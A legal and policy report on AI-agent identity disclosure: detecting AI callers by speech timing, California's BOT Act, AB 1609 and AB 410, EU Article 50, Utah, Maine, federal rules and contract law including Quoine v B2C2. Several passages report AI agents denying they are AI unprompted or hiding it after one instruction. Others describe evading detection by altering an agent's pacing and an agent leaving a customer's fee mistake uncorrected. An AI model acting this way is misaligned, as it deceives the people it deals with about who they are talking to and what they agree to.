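The researchers first tried to recognize AI by the sound of the voice, which barely worked, but the timing of the words was more useful. Software that converts speech to text also records when each word starts and ends. The researchers used these times to calculate seven measures from the first thing the other side said, including the typical gap between words, how much the gaps varied and how many words came per second. A synthetic voice tends to speak without the pauses people take to think and breathe. A statistical model combined the seven measures into a score for how machine-like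 the speech was.

The model gave a randomly chosen AI call a higher score than a randomly chosen human call 95.2% of the time (interval 90.2% to 99.0%). With a threshold meant to flag about 5% of people by mistake, it flagged 77% of the AI calls.

However, this test used only 67 AI calls and 62 human calls. The model needs at least four words, and most people say little more than "hello" when they pick up, so the comparison includes only the most talkative 13% (62 of 481 people). The AI calls also seem to have come from a single screening product, so the model may have learned that product's rhythm rather than a general sign of AI. Nobody has shown that it would recognize a bank's AI sales agent.

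The complete system combined the timing model with tools that detected beeps and searched the transcript for voicemail greetings and menus. The researchers tested it on 501 of the calls, including 35 that an AI had answered. It correctly labeled 16 of those 35 as AI, mistook 18 for voicemail and mistook one for a person. It almost always detected that no person had answered, but just over half the time it failed to detect that the machine could hold a conversation. It also labeled seven of 241 people as machines, and an agent that relies on the label might talk over them or hang up.

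Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could easily evade the timing method by changing an agent's pacing, and they argue that detection should not replace disclosure. American phone companies already use signatures to help confirm that a caller's number is genuine, but these don't show whether the speaker is a person or an AI. Two agents could identify themselves to each other with signatures like those on the web, though each would still have to find out what the other was allowed to agree to.

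## What does California require businesses to disclose?

California has no general rule that an AI agent must disclose what it is. The BOT Act, in force since July 2019, bans bots that deceive people to make a sale or influence an election. A business that hides that its agent is an AI but tells the truth about its product probably does not violate the act. AB 1609, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026, is stricter because it covers phone calls and does not depend on intent, but it applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. AB 410, a bill that would have required disclosure from businesses of every size, stalled in August 2025.

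### The BOT Act

The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), takes up about a page. A person or company breaks it only if all of these conditions hold:

- Bot: the messages come from an automated online account, and people are responsible for none or almost none of its actions and posts. The definition does not mention AI, so a scripted bot counts too. If a loan officer reads and sends every message that a chatbot drafts, the account is probably not a bot.
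- Online: the bot communicates on a public-facing website or app. An ordinary phone call does not seem to qualify, so the act probably does not cover Dana's call to the bakery owner.
- Counterparty: the bot deals with a person in California. Companies count as persons, so a business can be a victim as well as an offender.
- Identity: whoever uses the bot intends to mislead the other side about its being artificial.
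- Content: the purpose of misleading them is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
- Sale or vote: the deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.

A business that discloses the bot is not liable under the act. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people who deal with the bot, but the act sets no required wording or deadline. Timing could matter a great deal, because the company in the loan experiment lost fewer sales when the bot disclosed itself later. A business might argue that a line at the end of a chat is enough, but a prosecutor would reply that a disclosure after the sale is not reasonably designed to inform a buyer.

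A business that discloses that it is using a bot is not liable under this act, even if the bot then lies about the product. The business could still face a claim for fraud or false advertising under other laws.

### Why the act may not cover a truthful agent

Suppose the bank had put Dana in a chat window on its website instead of on the phone. It chose a human name and told the agent to avoid the subject of AI because it expected to renew more loans that way. The bank meant to mislead customers about Dana's identity. But if Dana quoted the right balance, rate and repayment terms, the bank did not deceive customers about the content of the messages and probably did not break the act, even if the bakery owner renewed only because a friendly person seemed to be asking.

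A prosecutor could answer that "I'm Dana from the loan team" is itself false content. But then almost every bot that misled people about its identity would also mislead them about content, so the separate condition about content would add almost nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The act's history also counts against this reading. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) summarizes an early version that banned undisclosed bots used "with the intention of misleading" Californians, with no separate condition about content or sales. The legislature later narrowed the ban. A prosecutor would have a better case if Dana claimed to have taken out the same loan, because a customer could treat that as evidence about the loan.

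The act also covers only people and companies that use a bot with intent to mislead. An agent with a human name may deny being AI without being told to, as in the tests by Gausen and colleagues. A business whose agent does this has no intent to mislead, so it does not break the act.

Much of the work AI agents do involves neither sales nor votes. For example, an agent that collects an overdue payment or interviews a job applicant is not obviously encouraging anyone to buy or sell.

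Short descriptions of the act tend to overstate its scope. The digital rights group EFF, for example, described it as requiring labels on all bots used to influence a commercial transaction or a vote.

### Does the act apply to small websites?

The act's ban applies to small websites as well as large ones. Summaries disagree about this because the act contains a figure of 10 million monthly American visitors. *Disclosure Requirements*, an online compliance guide, lists smaller platforms as "not covered". But the figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", and the act uses that term only to say that it imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers, such as web hosts. The ban itself uses the word "online", which is defined separately and has no minimum size, so it applies to a shop with 200 visitors a month. The law firm Perkins Coie also connects the figure only with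 service providers.

The definition is probably left over from an earlier draft. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed would have let users report bots to large platforms and required the platforms to investigate quickly and pass information to the attorney general. EFF warned that a provision in the original bill would lead to the removal of lawful human speech, probably because anyone could have reported a person as a bot. The legislature took the provision out.

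### Enforcement of the BOT Act

The BOT Act has no penalty clause. According to Perkins Coie, the act gives individuals no right to sue, but the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. A prosecutor would have to prove what the business intended. The best evidence would be internal documents or the agent's instructions, which customers cannot see.

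Two later legislative analyses, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), describe the act as current law but cite no case or penalty under it. This is weak evidence of little enforcement, because such analyses are not searches of court records.

### The bill that would have covered everyone

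In 2025, Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed a much simpler duty. Under the amended text in AGORA's *California AB 410*, anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it:

- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person,
- answered truthfully if the person then asked, and
- did not try to mislead anyone about its identity.

The bill combined upfront disclosure with disclosure on request. The duty did not depend on intent, false content or a sale, so Dana would have had to disclose in a chat window even when telling the truth. The attorney general or a local prosecutor could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation.

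The duty to answer truthfully would probably have been the hardest to meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered an opening disclosure relatively simple to program, and suggested that businesses could use automated tests to find false answers. Even the best model in *RealityTest* failed to disclose in 7.7% of cases. If customers asked such an agent 10,000 times whether it was an AI, up to 770 answers could have broken the rule, costing the business up to $770,000. A business could probably have avoided most of these violations by instructing its agent to disclose.

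AB 410 was narrower than the BOT Act in one way. Its definition of a bot covered only generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or sound, and only if a reasonable person could believe it was human. A bot that followed a fixed script would no longer have counted, even if it seemed human.

The sponsor, the National AI Youth Council, called the BOT Act's focus on intent outdated. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy defended that focus, arguing that the law should target harmful and deceptive bots because whistleblowers may one day use bots to publish information anonymously. EFF told the committee that requiring disclosure from every chatbot would violate the First Amendment. It said some chatbots only deliver answers that people wrote in advance, so a rule about those bots would regulate people's speech.

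The committee disagreed with EFF. It noted that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules and that a bot could still discuss any subject once it had identified itself. It also argued that the output of generative AI is only loosely connected to its programmers' own speech, because they do not decide its content. But it conceded that a bot could follow a person's message so closely that the rule would affect that person's rights. The final definition addressed part of EFF's objection by excluding bots that only deliver prewritten answers.

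The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and a Senate committee approved it by 13 to 0 in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee then placed it on the suspense file, a list of bills set aside for a decision about cost, and held it there on August 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), which gives no reason. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) notes that the legislative session ended on August 31, 2026, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

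### AB 1609 and large businesses

AB 1609 prohibits businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing that a customer service chatbot is a human, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). These businesses must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial and not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

A customer service chatbot is an AI system, including a voice agent, that converses in a human-like way and serves existing or prospective customers in connection with the sale or delivery of goods or services. The business must make the disclosure in the medium of the conversation, so a customer on the phone has to hear it, not just be able to read it on the website.

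A prosecutor does not have to prove intent, because the test is what people are likely to believe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) explains that the bill treats generative AI chatbots as potentially deceptive whatever the business intends. Experiments could help a prosecutor show that people are likely to be misled. In Yan and colleagues' group chats, people identified fewer than a third of the AI agents as AI. The final standard, "likely to be misled", is also easier to prove than the one in the version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in June, which required disclosure only if a reasonable person "would be misled".

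The ban on posing as a human has no exception for accidents. If a retailer's agent tells a customer that it is human, the retailer has probably broken the law, though a court might first have to decide that the agent's words count as the retailer's. The retailer could try to rely on a clause that excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond its control. But false answers about being human are a known problem with agents that have human names, and a business can test for them before deploying an agent.

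AB 1609 does not specify when a business must disclose. Disclosing late would be risky because the customer is likely to be misled until then. Vague wording, like the "smart customer service" that the Chinese truck drivers heard, would also be risky.

Most of the law concerns customers' access to a person. If a customer asks for one during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to set an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. A business meets the good-faith standard by following commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, but that allowance does not extend to the duties concerning identity.

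AB 1609 has no starting date of its own and no urgency clause. GovBuddy notes that most California laws without either take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. The bill's text also mentions January 1, 2027 twice, in clauses about types of customer service that a business does not yet offer. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the same date.

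### What counts as one violation?

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, and customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define a violation. That gap could matter more than the amounts. In an earlier example, a business gained $400,000 by concealing its agent in 100,000 contacts. If every contact is a violation, the maximum penalty for a large business that did the same is:

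$5,000 + 99,999 × $10,000 ≈ $1 billion

If the whole campaign counts as a single violation, the maximum penalty is $5,000, or one-eightieth of the gain. The April version would have let the attorney general adopt regulations, which could have settled how to count violations, but the legislature removed that power from the final text. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can usually pay the penalty, unlike the small company in the earlier example.

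The table compares AB 1609 with the BOT Act and with AB 410 as amended.

| | BOT Act | AB 410 | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone | Anyone | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue |
| Must an agent that is truthful about the product disclose that it is AI? | Probably not | Yes, if it could pass for a human | Yes, if people are likely to take it for a human |
| Does it cover phone calls? | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
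| Does it protect businesses as counterparties? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500, under the unfair competition law | $1,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not passed | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### The arguments over AB 1609

Supporters and opponents argued mainly about customers' access to human agents. The bill's sponsor, the labor union Communications Workers of America District 9, wrote that AI tools trap customers in loops of scripted answers and threaten workers' jobs. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, presented disclosure and access to a person as the two halves of the bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, he promised "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom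 Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents found customer service chatbots frustrating and 88% preferred to talk to a human. These figures support a right to reach a person more than a duty to disclose, because a customer who keeps getting the same scripted answer has usually worked out that it comes from a bot.

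Opponents objected mainly to the bill's cost and time limits. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote for a coalition of business groups that the bill would raise costs and might make service worse. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized a March version that gave businesses only five minutes to connect a customer with a person. The legislature then extended the limit to 15 minutes and added the good-faith standard.

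InternetWorks, a trade group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a company offering a chatbot to a few users would have to provide human support for all its users, even on free services. It said companies might then drop useful AI tools and leave customers with help pages. It also argued that time limits push staff to hurry and that recordings of phone calls can expose sensitive information. The final law addresses some of these objections. It does not cover services with a free option, and it does not require a business without phone service to start one. But large businesses that charge for everything will still have to pay for support staff, and rushed support could be a problem.

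The passages the two committees quoted from opponents' letters contain no objection to disclosing AI. Large companies may expect disclosure to do them little harm when the customer starts the conversation.

### Companion chatbots

A separate law, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026 to companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs, for example by acting as a friend. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. As passed, SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* adds that it excludes many tools for business operations.

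Because of the word "only", a shop may lose the exclusion if its agent chats with lonely customers every evening and remembers their troubles. The shop could then face private lawsuits, which SB 243 allows but AB 1609 does not. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the governor signed two amendments to SB 243 on September 10, the more substantial of which adds protections for children.

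### Four cases

For example, a customer in Fresno phones a retailer with $2 billion in revenue about a late sofa. A voice agent named Maya finds the sofa and then offers a protection plan. The BOT Act probably does not apply, because the conversation is by phone, but AB 1609 will cover such calls from January 1, 2027. If Maya could pass for a person, the retailer will have to disclose aloud that Maya is an AI. Maya must not claim to be human, and the retailer will have to try to connect the customer with a person on request.

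If the retailer phones the customer instead, an older California rule on automatic dialing may also apply. It requires a live person to introduce a prerecorded message, ask whether the customer agrees to hear it and disclose any artificial voice. It is unclear whether the rule covers an AI agent, because the agent composes its replies during the call. AB 1609 defines a customer's residence by the address on the account, so it may not apply if the person called has never bought anything from the retailer.

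Another example is a mattress shop with $3 million in sales and a chat agent called Sam on its website. The shop is too small for AB 1609, but the BOT Act applies however few visitors the site has. If Sam describes the mattresses accurately, the shop can probably let customers believe that Sam is a person. If the shop tells Sam to write "I've slept on this one for two years", it uses a false identity to support a false statement about the product, and it probably breaks the act. If the model makes up that sentence without being told to, the shop has no intent to deceive, though false advertising law might still apply. A clear statement at the top of the chat that Sam is a bot would protect the shop under the BOT Act in all these cases.

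AB 1609 mostly doesn't cover negotiations between firms, because it exempts channels meant only for business-to-business communication. If a flour mill's agent negotiated next year's prices with a bakery over such a channel, the law would not apply, however large the mill was. The BOT Act does protect companies, but only on a public-facing site or app, and a private email thread or a portal for approved buyers may not qualify. On a public site, the mill could have its agent pose as a human sales manager and truthfully write that wheat has risen 6% since June without breaking the act. The mill would probably break it if the agent invented a rival buyer on the mill's orders to get a higher price.

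In the last case, the bakery owner sends an agent to buy almonds. AB 1609 imposes no duties on the owner, because it regulates only large businesses. The BOT Act applies to individuals and covers purchases as well as sales, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that logs in to the owner's account and fills in an order form. This is because the agent makes no false statement, and the owner has used the account for years, so a person is responsible for many of the account's actions. So neither law seems to require an agent like Comet to identify itself to Amazon, although Amazon's terms do. The owner could still break the BOT Act by using an agent that has its own account, poses as a person in a shop's chat and invents a cheaper offer to get a discount.

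## What do other disclosure laws and contract law require?

The European Union's disclosure rule is much broader than California's. Since August 2, 2026, almost any AI agent that deals with a person in the EU has had to disclose that it is an AI, whether it writes or phones and whether the person is a consumer or a business owner. Most American rules protect only consumers, and Utah's usually applies only when the customer asks. Dana's call to the bakery owner would therefore require a disclosure in Lisbon but probably not in Salt Lake City. Under American contract law, the loan agreement would usually bind both sides even if the owner never learned that Dana was software.

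### Who owes the duty in the EU

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act puts the duty on the provider of an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as a person or organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds Dana itself is a provider. If the bank rents a finished agent from a software company, the software company owes the duty and the bank is only a deployer, the act's term for an organization that uses an AI system.

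The provider must ensure that the system informs people, no matter who uses it. This resembles the "disclosure by design" that Gausen and colleagues proposed. Many models hide that they are AI after a single sentence of instructions, and a software company that sells an agent that does this would probably not comply. A bank that wrote the sentence might not itself break Article 50(1), though it could break the EU's ban on misleading consumers. Article 50 does not expressly bind companies that supply only the underlying model, but the Commission encourages them to help.

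Disclosure is required only if the system also deals with people directly. If a loan officer reads a chatbot's draft before sending it to a customer, the chatbot isn't dealing with the customer directly, so the bank doesn't have to disclose it. But the Commission warns that the possibility of human review is not enough. An officer who sends two hundred drafts an hour has probably not reviewed them properly.

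### What an agent must disclose in the EU

The disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. On the phone, the Commission suggests a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone, a clause in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough.

One clear statement at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, as in financial advice, insurance and complaints. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

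Under the guidelines, agents that book, buy or negotiate must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. Dana would have to name the bank or the broker, but would not have to disclose the commission, the target rate or the limits of its authority. This duty is less certain than the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, because Article 50(1) itself mentions only the latter. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that agents don't have to name their principal.

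A provider often cannot know in advance whether its agent will interact with people, so the European Commission says the agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that communication purely between machines is exempt. An agent that only fills in a shop's order form is therefore probably exempt, but it would have to identify itself as an AI in an email to the shop's staff.

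Private individuals who use an AI agent for personal purposes don't have to disclose it, but the agent's provider still has a disclosure duty. A tenant in the EU who has an agent negotiate the rent therefore can't count on keeping that from the landlord. The tenant might want to, because players labeled AI earned about 18% less in the bargaining game.

### When AI use is obvious

A provider doesn't have to disclose an AI if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with one. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. Knowing that chatbots exist does not make it obvious that a particular helper is a chatbot. If the general public can use the system, the provider also has to consider children, older people and people with disabilities. A coding assistant for professional programmers qualifies for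 the exception, but a helpdesk chatbot that customers may mistake for a person does not.

The experiments support a narrow reading, since people missed most of the AI agents in group chats. Even the video agents would probably not qualify, because about a fifth of participants said they needed more than ten seconds to recognize them as AI or never did.

### Penalties in the EU

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A retailer with €2 billion in turnover could pay up to €60 million, and a mattress shop with €3 million up to €90,000. Because the maximum depends on turnover rather than the number of customers, it matters less what counts as one violation, which California's AB 1609 leaves open.

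National authorities enforce most of the rule, and they can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone affected. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model.

### Utah and Maine

Utah's main rule, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the customer asks. The customer must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or AI. Some people in *RealityTest* asked personal questions instead, which would probably not trigger Utah's rule but might trigger the EU's, where signs of confusion are enough.

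Licensed professionals in Utah have a stricter duty to disclose AI. For example, an accountant whose AI agent gives a client personal financial advice must disclose that the client is dealing with AI at the start of a call or before a written conversation. A business or professional can avoid enforcement under either rule if the agent discloses that it is an AI at the start and throughout the interaction. Utah accepts the description "artificial intelligence assistant".

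A business in Utah can't escape liability under the state's consumer laws by arguing that its AI made the false statement. This rule covers a case that California's BOT Act does not, in which a business's agent denies being AI without being instructed to.

Maine's rule is closer to the EU's, but it protects only consumers. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires a clear notice when a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe that a chatbot is human. It covers text and sound and applies to companies of any size, regardless of intent. The Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures*, however, sets a fine of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation and requires the attorney general to prove that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

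| | EU, Article 50(1) | Utah, consumer sales | Utah, licensed services | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The AI system's provider | The business | The licensed professional | Whoever uses a chatbot to trade with consumers |
| What triggers the duty | Direct contact with a person, unless the AI is obvious | A clear question from the customer | A high-risk interaction, such as personal financial advice | A reasonable consumer might take the chatbot for a human |
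| Upfront or on request | Both | On request | Upfront | No time specified |
| Phone calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dealings between firms | Yes, if the AI deals with a person | Mostly no | Unclear | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 per violation | $10,000 per intentional violation |

### Texas, companion chatbots and federal preemption

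Texas may extend its AI disclosure rule to businesses in general. A provision the Legislature passed in 2025 requires government agencies to tell consumers, before or at the time of the interaction, when they are interacting with an AI system. It also covers health care providers that use AI in a service or treatment, but not ordinary sellers. House Bill 914, filed by Representative Suleman Lalani, would apply the requirement to businesses from September 1, 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. As of December 4, 2026, the bill was only a proposal for the 2027 session.

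The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, but many of the new laws do little for people buying from AI agents. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require disclosure. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report that every one except Hawaii's has an exception for chatbots used for business purposes. From 2027, a person in Nebraska will therefore have a right to disclosure when chatting with a companion chatbot, but may not have one when a store's AI agent offers a warranty.

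Federal law could override the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress does not seem to have passed a general ban on such laws as of early December 2026, so businesses should still expect to follow them.

### Federal rules on calls and deception

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A business generally needs consent before it uses such a voice to call a mobile number, and people who did not consent can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful.

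The act also requires the caller to name the responsible business at the start of the message. The bakery owner would therefore learn which business was responsible for the call, but not necessarily that Dana was an AI. Even if the owner had consented to artificial voices, they might not know, since they may have agreed in a loan application years earlier. In 2024, the FCC proposed a separate duty to disclose AI-generated calls, which suggests that the existing rules did not contain one.

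The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in general, and the states have similar laws. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The loan experiment would help a regulator prove materiality, because disclosure sharply reduced purchases. The freight experiment would help less, because disclosure did not change drivers' willingness to take a load. There seems to be no settled rule that a business deceives customers simply by not mentioning its AI.

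### Does the deal stand?

If the bakery owner signs the renewal and discovers a month later that Dana is software, that discovery alone does not cancel the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts with each other or with a person. A contract between two programs can be valid even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's actions are legally attributable to the party it would bind.

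These rules also work against the bank. If Dana makes a firm offer of 8.4% and the owner accepts, the bank can't get out of the deal merely because no loan officer approved the rate. The bank could avoid this by having Dana say that every offer needs approval.

The 1999 act also lets someone who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent, such as typing 200 instead of 20, undo it if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A customer who thinks a person is handling the order has no reason to look for this right.

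### The UNCITRAL model law

American lawmakers wrote these rules long before businesses had AI agents that could bargain. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, has published a newer template, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning they may respond differently to the same input, as many AI agents do. The template has no force until a country enacts it.

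Like the American rules, it does not let courts reject a contract only because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article then adds an exception. The other side cannot rely on an action if:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it, and
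- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the bakery's agent orders 200 kilograms of almonds instead of 20, the order counts as the owner's. An online shop that has never dealt with the bakery has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the owner would probably have to pay. But a supplier that has delivered 20 kilograms every month for two years might have to check whether the order is correct. Identity disclosure could help the owner, because a supplier that knows it is dealing with an AI agent may have more reason to question an odd order.

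The model law leaves it to other laws to determine whether anyone must disclose an AI and what the consequences of false or missing information are.

### When concealment is a misrepresentation

The owner's best argument for canceling the loan would be misrepresentation. According to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, a party can cancel if a false statement led them to agree and they were justified in relying on it. The statement must also be either fraudulent or material. It is material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knows it would probably lead this particular person to agree.

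How strong the owner's case is depends on how the mistake came about:

- The owner never asks, and Dana quotes the right terms under a human name. Silence counts as a false statement only in limited situations, such as a relationship of trust, so the claim is weak.
- The bank adds recorded office noise to the call and tells Dana to change the subject when customers ask about AI. Deliberately keeping someone from learning a fact can count as denying it, so the claim is stronger.
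- The owner asks, and Dana claims to be human. This is a plainly false statement. If the bank never told Dana to lie, it may not have acted fraudulently, and the owner would have to show that the lie was material.

The loan experiment suggests that a caller's identity affects whether people agree. The bank would reply that the rate, term and repayment rules were the same whoever read them out. A court would probably take the lie more seriously if the customer was paying partly for a human, as with a personal coach.

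Winning might not help the owner much, because canceling a loan means paying the money back. If the rate was fair, the owner has no obvious financial loss to claim. Violating a disclosure law does not automatically cancel the contract, though a Utah court can order a business to give up the money it received and pay it to injured customers.

### Quoine v B2C2

A different problem arises when one party makes a mistake and the other party, acting through software, benefits from it. Courts normally ask whether the other party knew of the mistake, but software has no knowledge in the ordinary sense. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on whose knowledge counts instead.

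Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a company that traded there with its own software. On April 19, 2017, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin in 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. It received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which were worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate (309.25 × 0.04). The trades came about in three steps:

1. Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed its own orders. That program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. It normally supplied most of the platform's orders, so few remained.
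2. B2C2's program usually calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders.
3. Two other customers were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The platform's software valued their positions at the abnormal prices, treated the loans as unsafe and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

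Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term of the platform that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine argued that the two buyers had made a mistake about the price. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that in Singapore a contract is void at common law if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. The court looked to the programmer for this knowledge. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), it asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and then whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of such a mistake.

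The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only as it was when he wrote the program. The appeal court extended the period to the moment of each contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. A programmer who later learns of an error and lets the program keep running could therefore still lose the case.

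Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that B2C2 won its contract claim by four judges to one. The majority found no mistake that could undo the trades because, in its view, the buyers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought a reasonable trader who knew about the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

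### Does the reasoning fit AI agents?

The majority's approach fits AI agents poorly. B2C2's program was deterministic. The court said that such a program always produces the same output from the same input and does just what its programmer told it to do. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so it made sense to ask what he knew when he chose it.

Nobody chooses an AI agent's sentences in advance. The company that trained the model knows nothing about the bakery's loan, and the bank that wrote Dana's instructions does not know how Dana will answer when the owner asks about early repayment. The court's reasoning depends on whether a person could predict what the program would do. Some AI models can be set to give the same answer to the same input every time, but the bank still could not foresee that answer.

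Suppose the owner tells Dana, "I'm glad there's no fee for early repayment." There is a fee, but Dana moves on to the signature without correcting the mistake. If a human loan officer had noticed the mistake and kept quiet, the owner could argue that the bank knew about it. With Dana, there may be no person at the bank who knew. An owner who mistook Dana for a human could lose this protection without realizing it.

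The court's test still works in some cases. A bank that instructs its agent never to correct customers' mistakes about fees has the kind of intention the court looked for. So does a bank that reads transcripts of calls in which the agent left such mistakes uncorrected and lets it continue, because the period the test covers runs until each contract is made.

UNCITRAL's optional article is easier to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected rather than on what a programmer knew. It might also have changed the result in *Quoine*, if the platform's purchases counted as the buyers' own actions. The buyers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and B2C2, as a professional trading firm, could probably be expected to know that. But the article lets the parties agree on a different rule, and B2C2 might have argued that the platform's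 terms did so by making every filled order final.

Firms that deal with each other regularly can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in their contracts who pays for an agent's mistakes. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft. A flour mill and a bakery could agree, for example, that any order above twice the usual quantity needs a person's approval.

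## Does mandatory disclosure reduce harm?

Mandatory identity disclosure reduces deception about identity but seems to do little against the other harms an AI agent can cause. In most experiments on persuasion, an AI label had no measurable effect on how much people changed their minds. Telling people what the AI was trying to achieve halved its influence in one experiment but had no clear effect on people's choices or judgments in two others. There seems to be no published study that measures harm before and after a disclosure law took effect, so both sides of the debate rely on experiments and guesses about how businesses would respond.

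Five harms need separate treatment, because disclosure affects each one differently:

- Deception about identity: the bakery owner believes that Dana is a person. Disclosure ends this harm once the owner hears and understands it.
- Covert steering: Dana pushes the loan that pays its principal best while seeming to give neutral advice. An owner who knows that Dana is software still doesn't know which loan that is.
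- Worse terms: the owner accepts 8.4% when another lender would charge 7.9%. Comparing offers helps here, whoever makes them.
- Fraud: the caller has no loan to offer and wants the owner's bank details. A fraudster already breaks the law and has little reason to obey one more rule.
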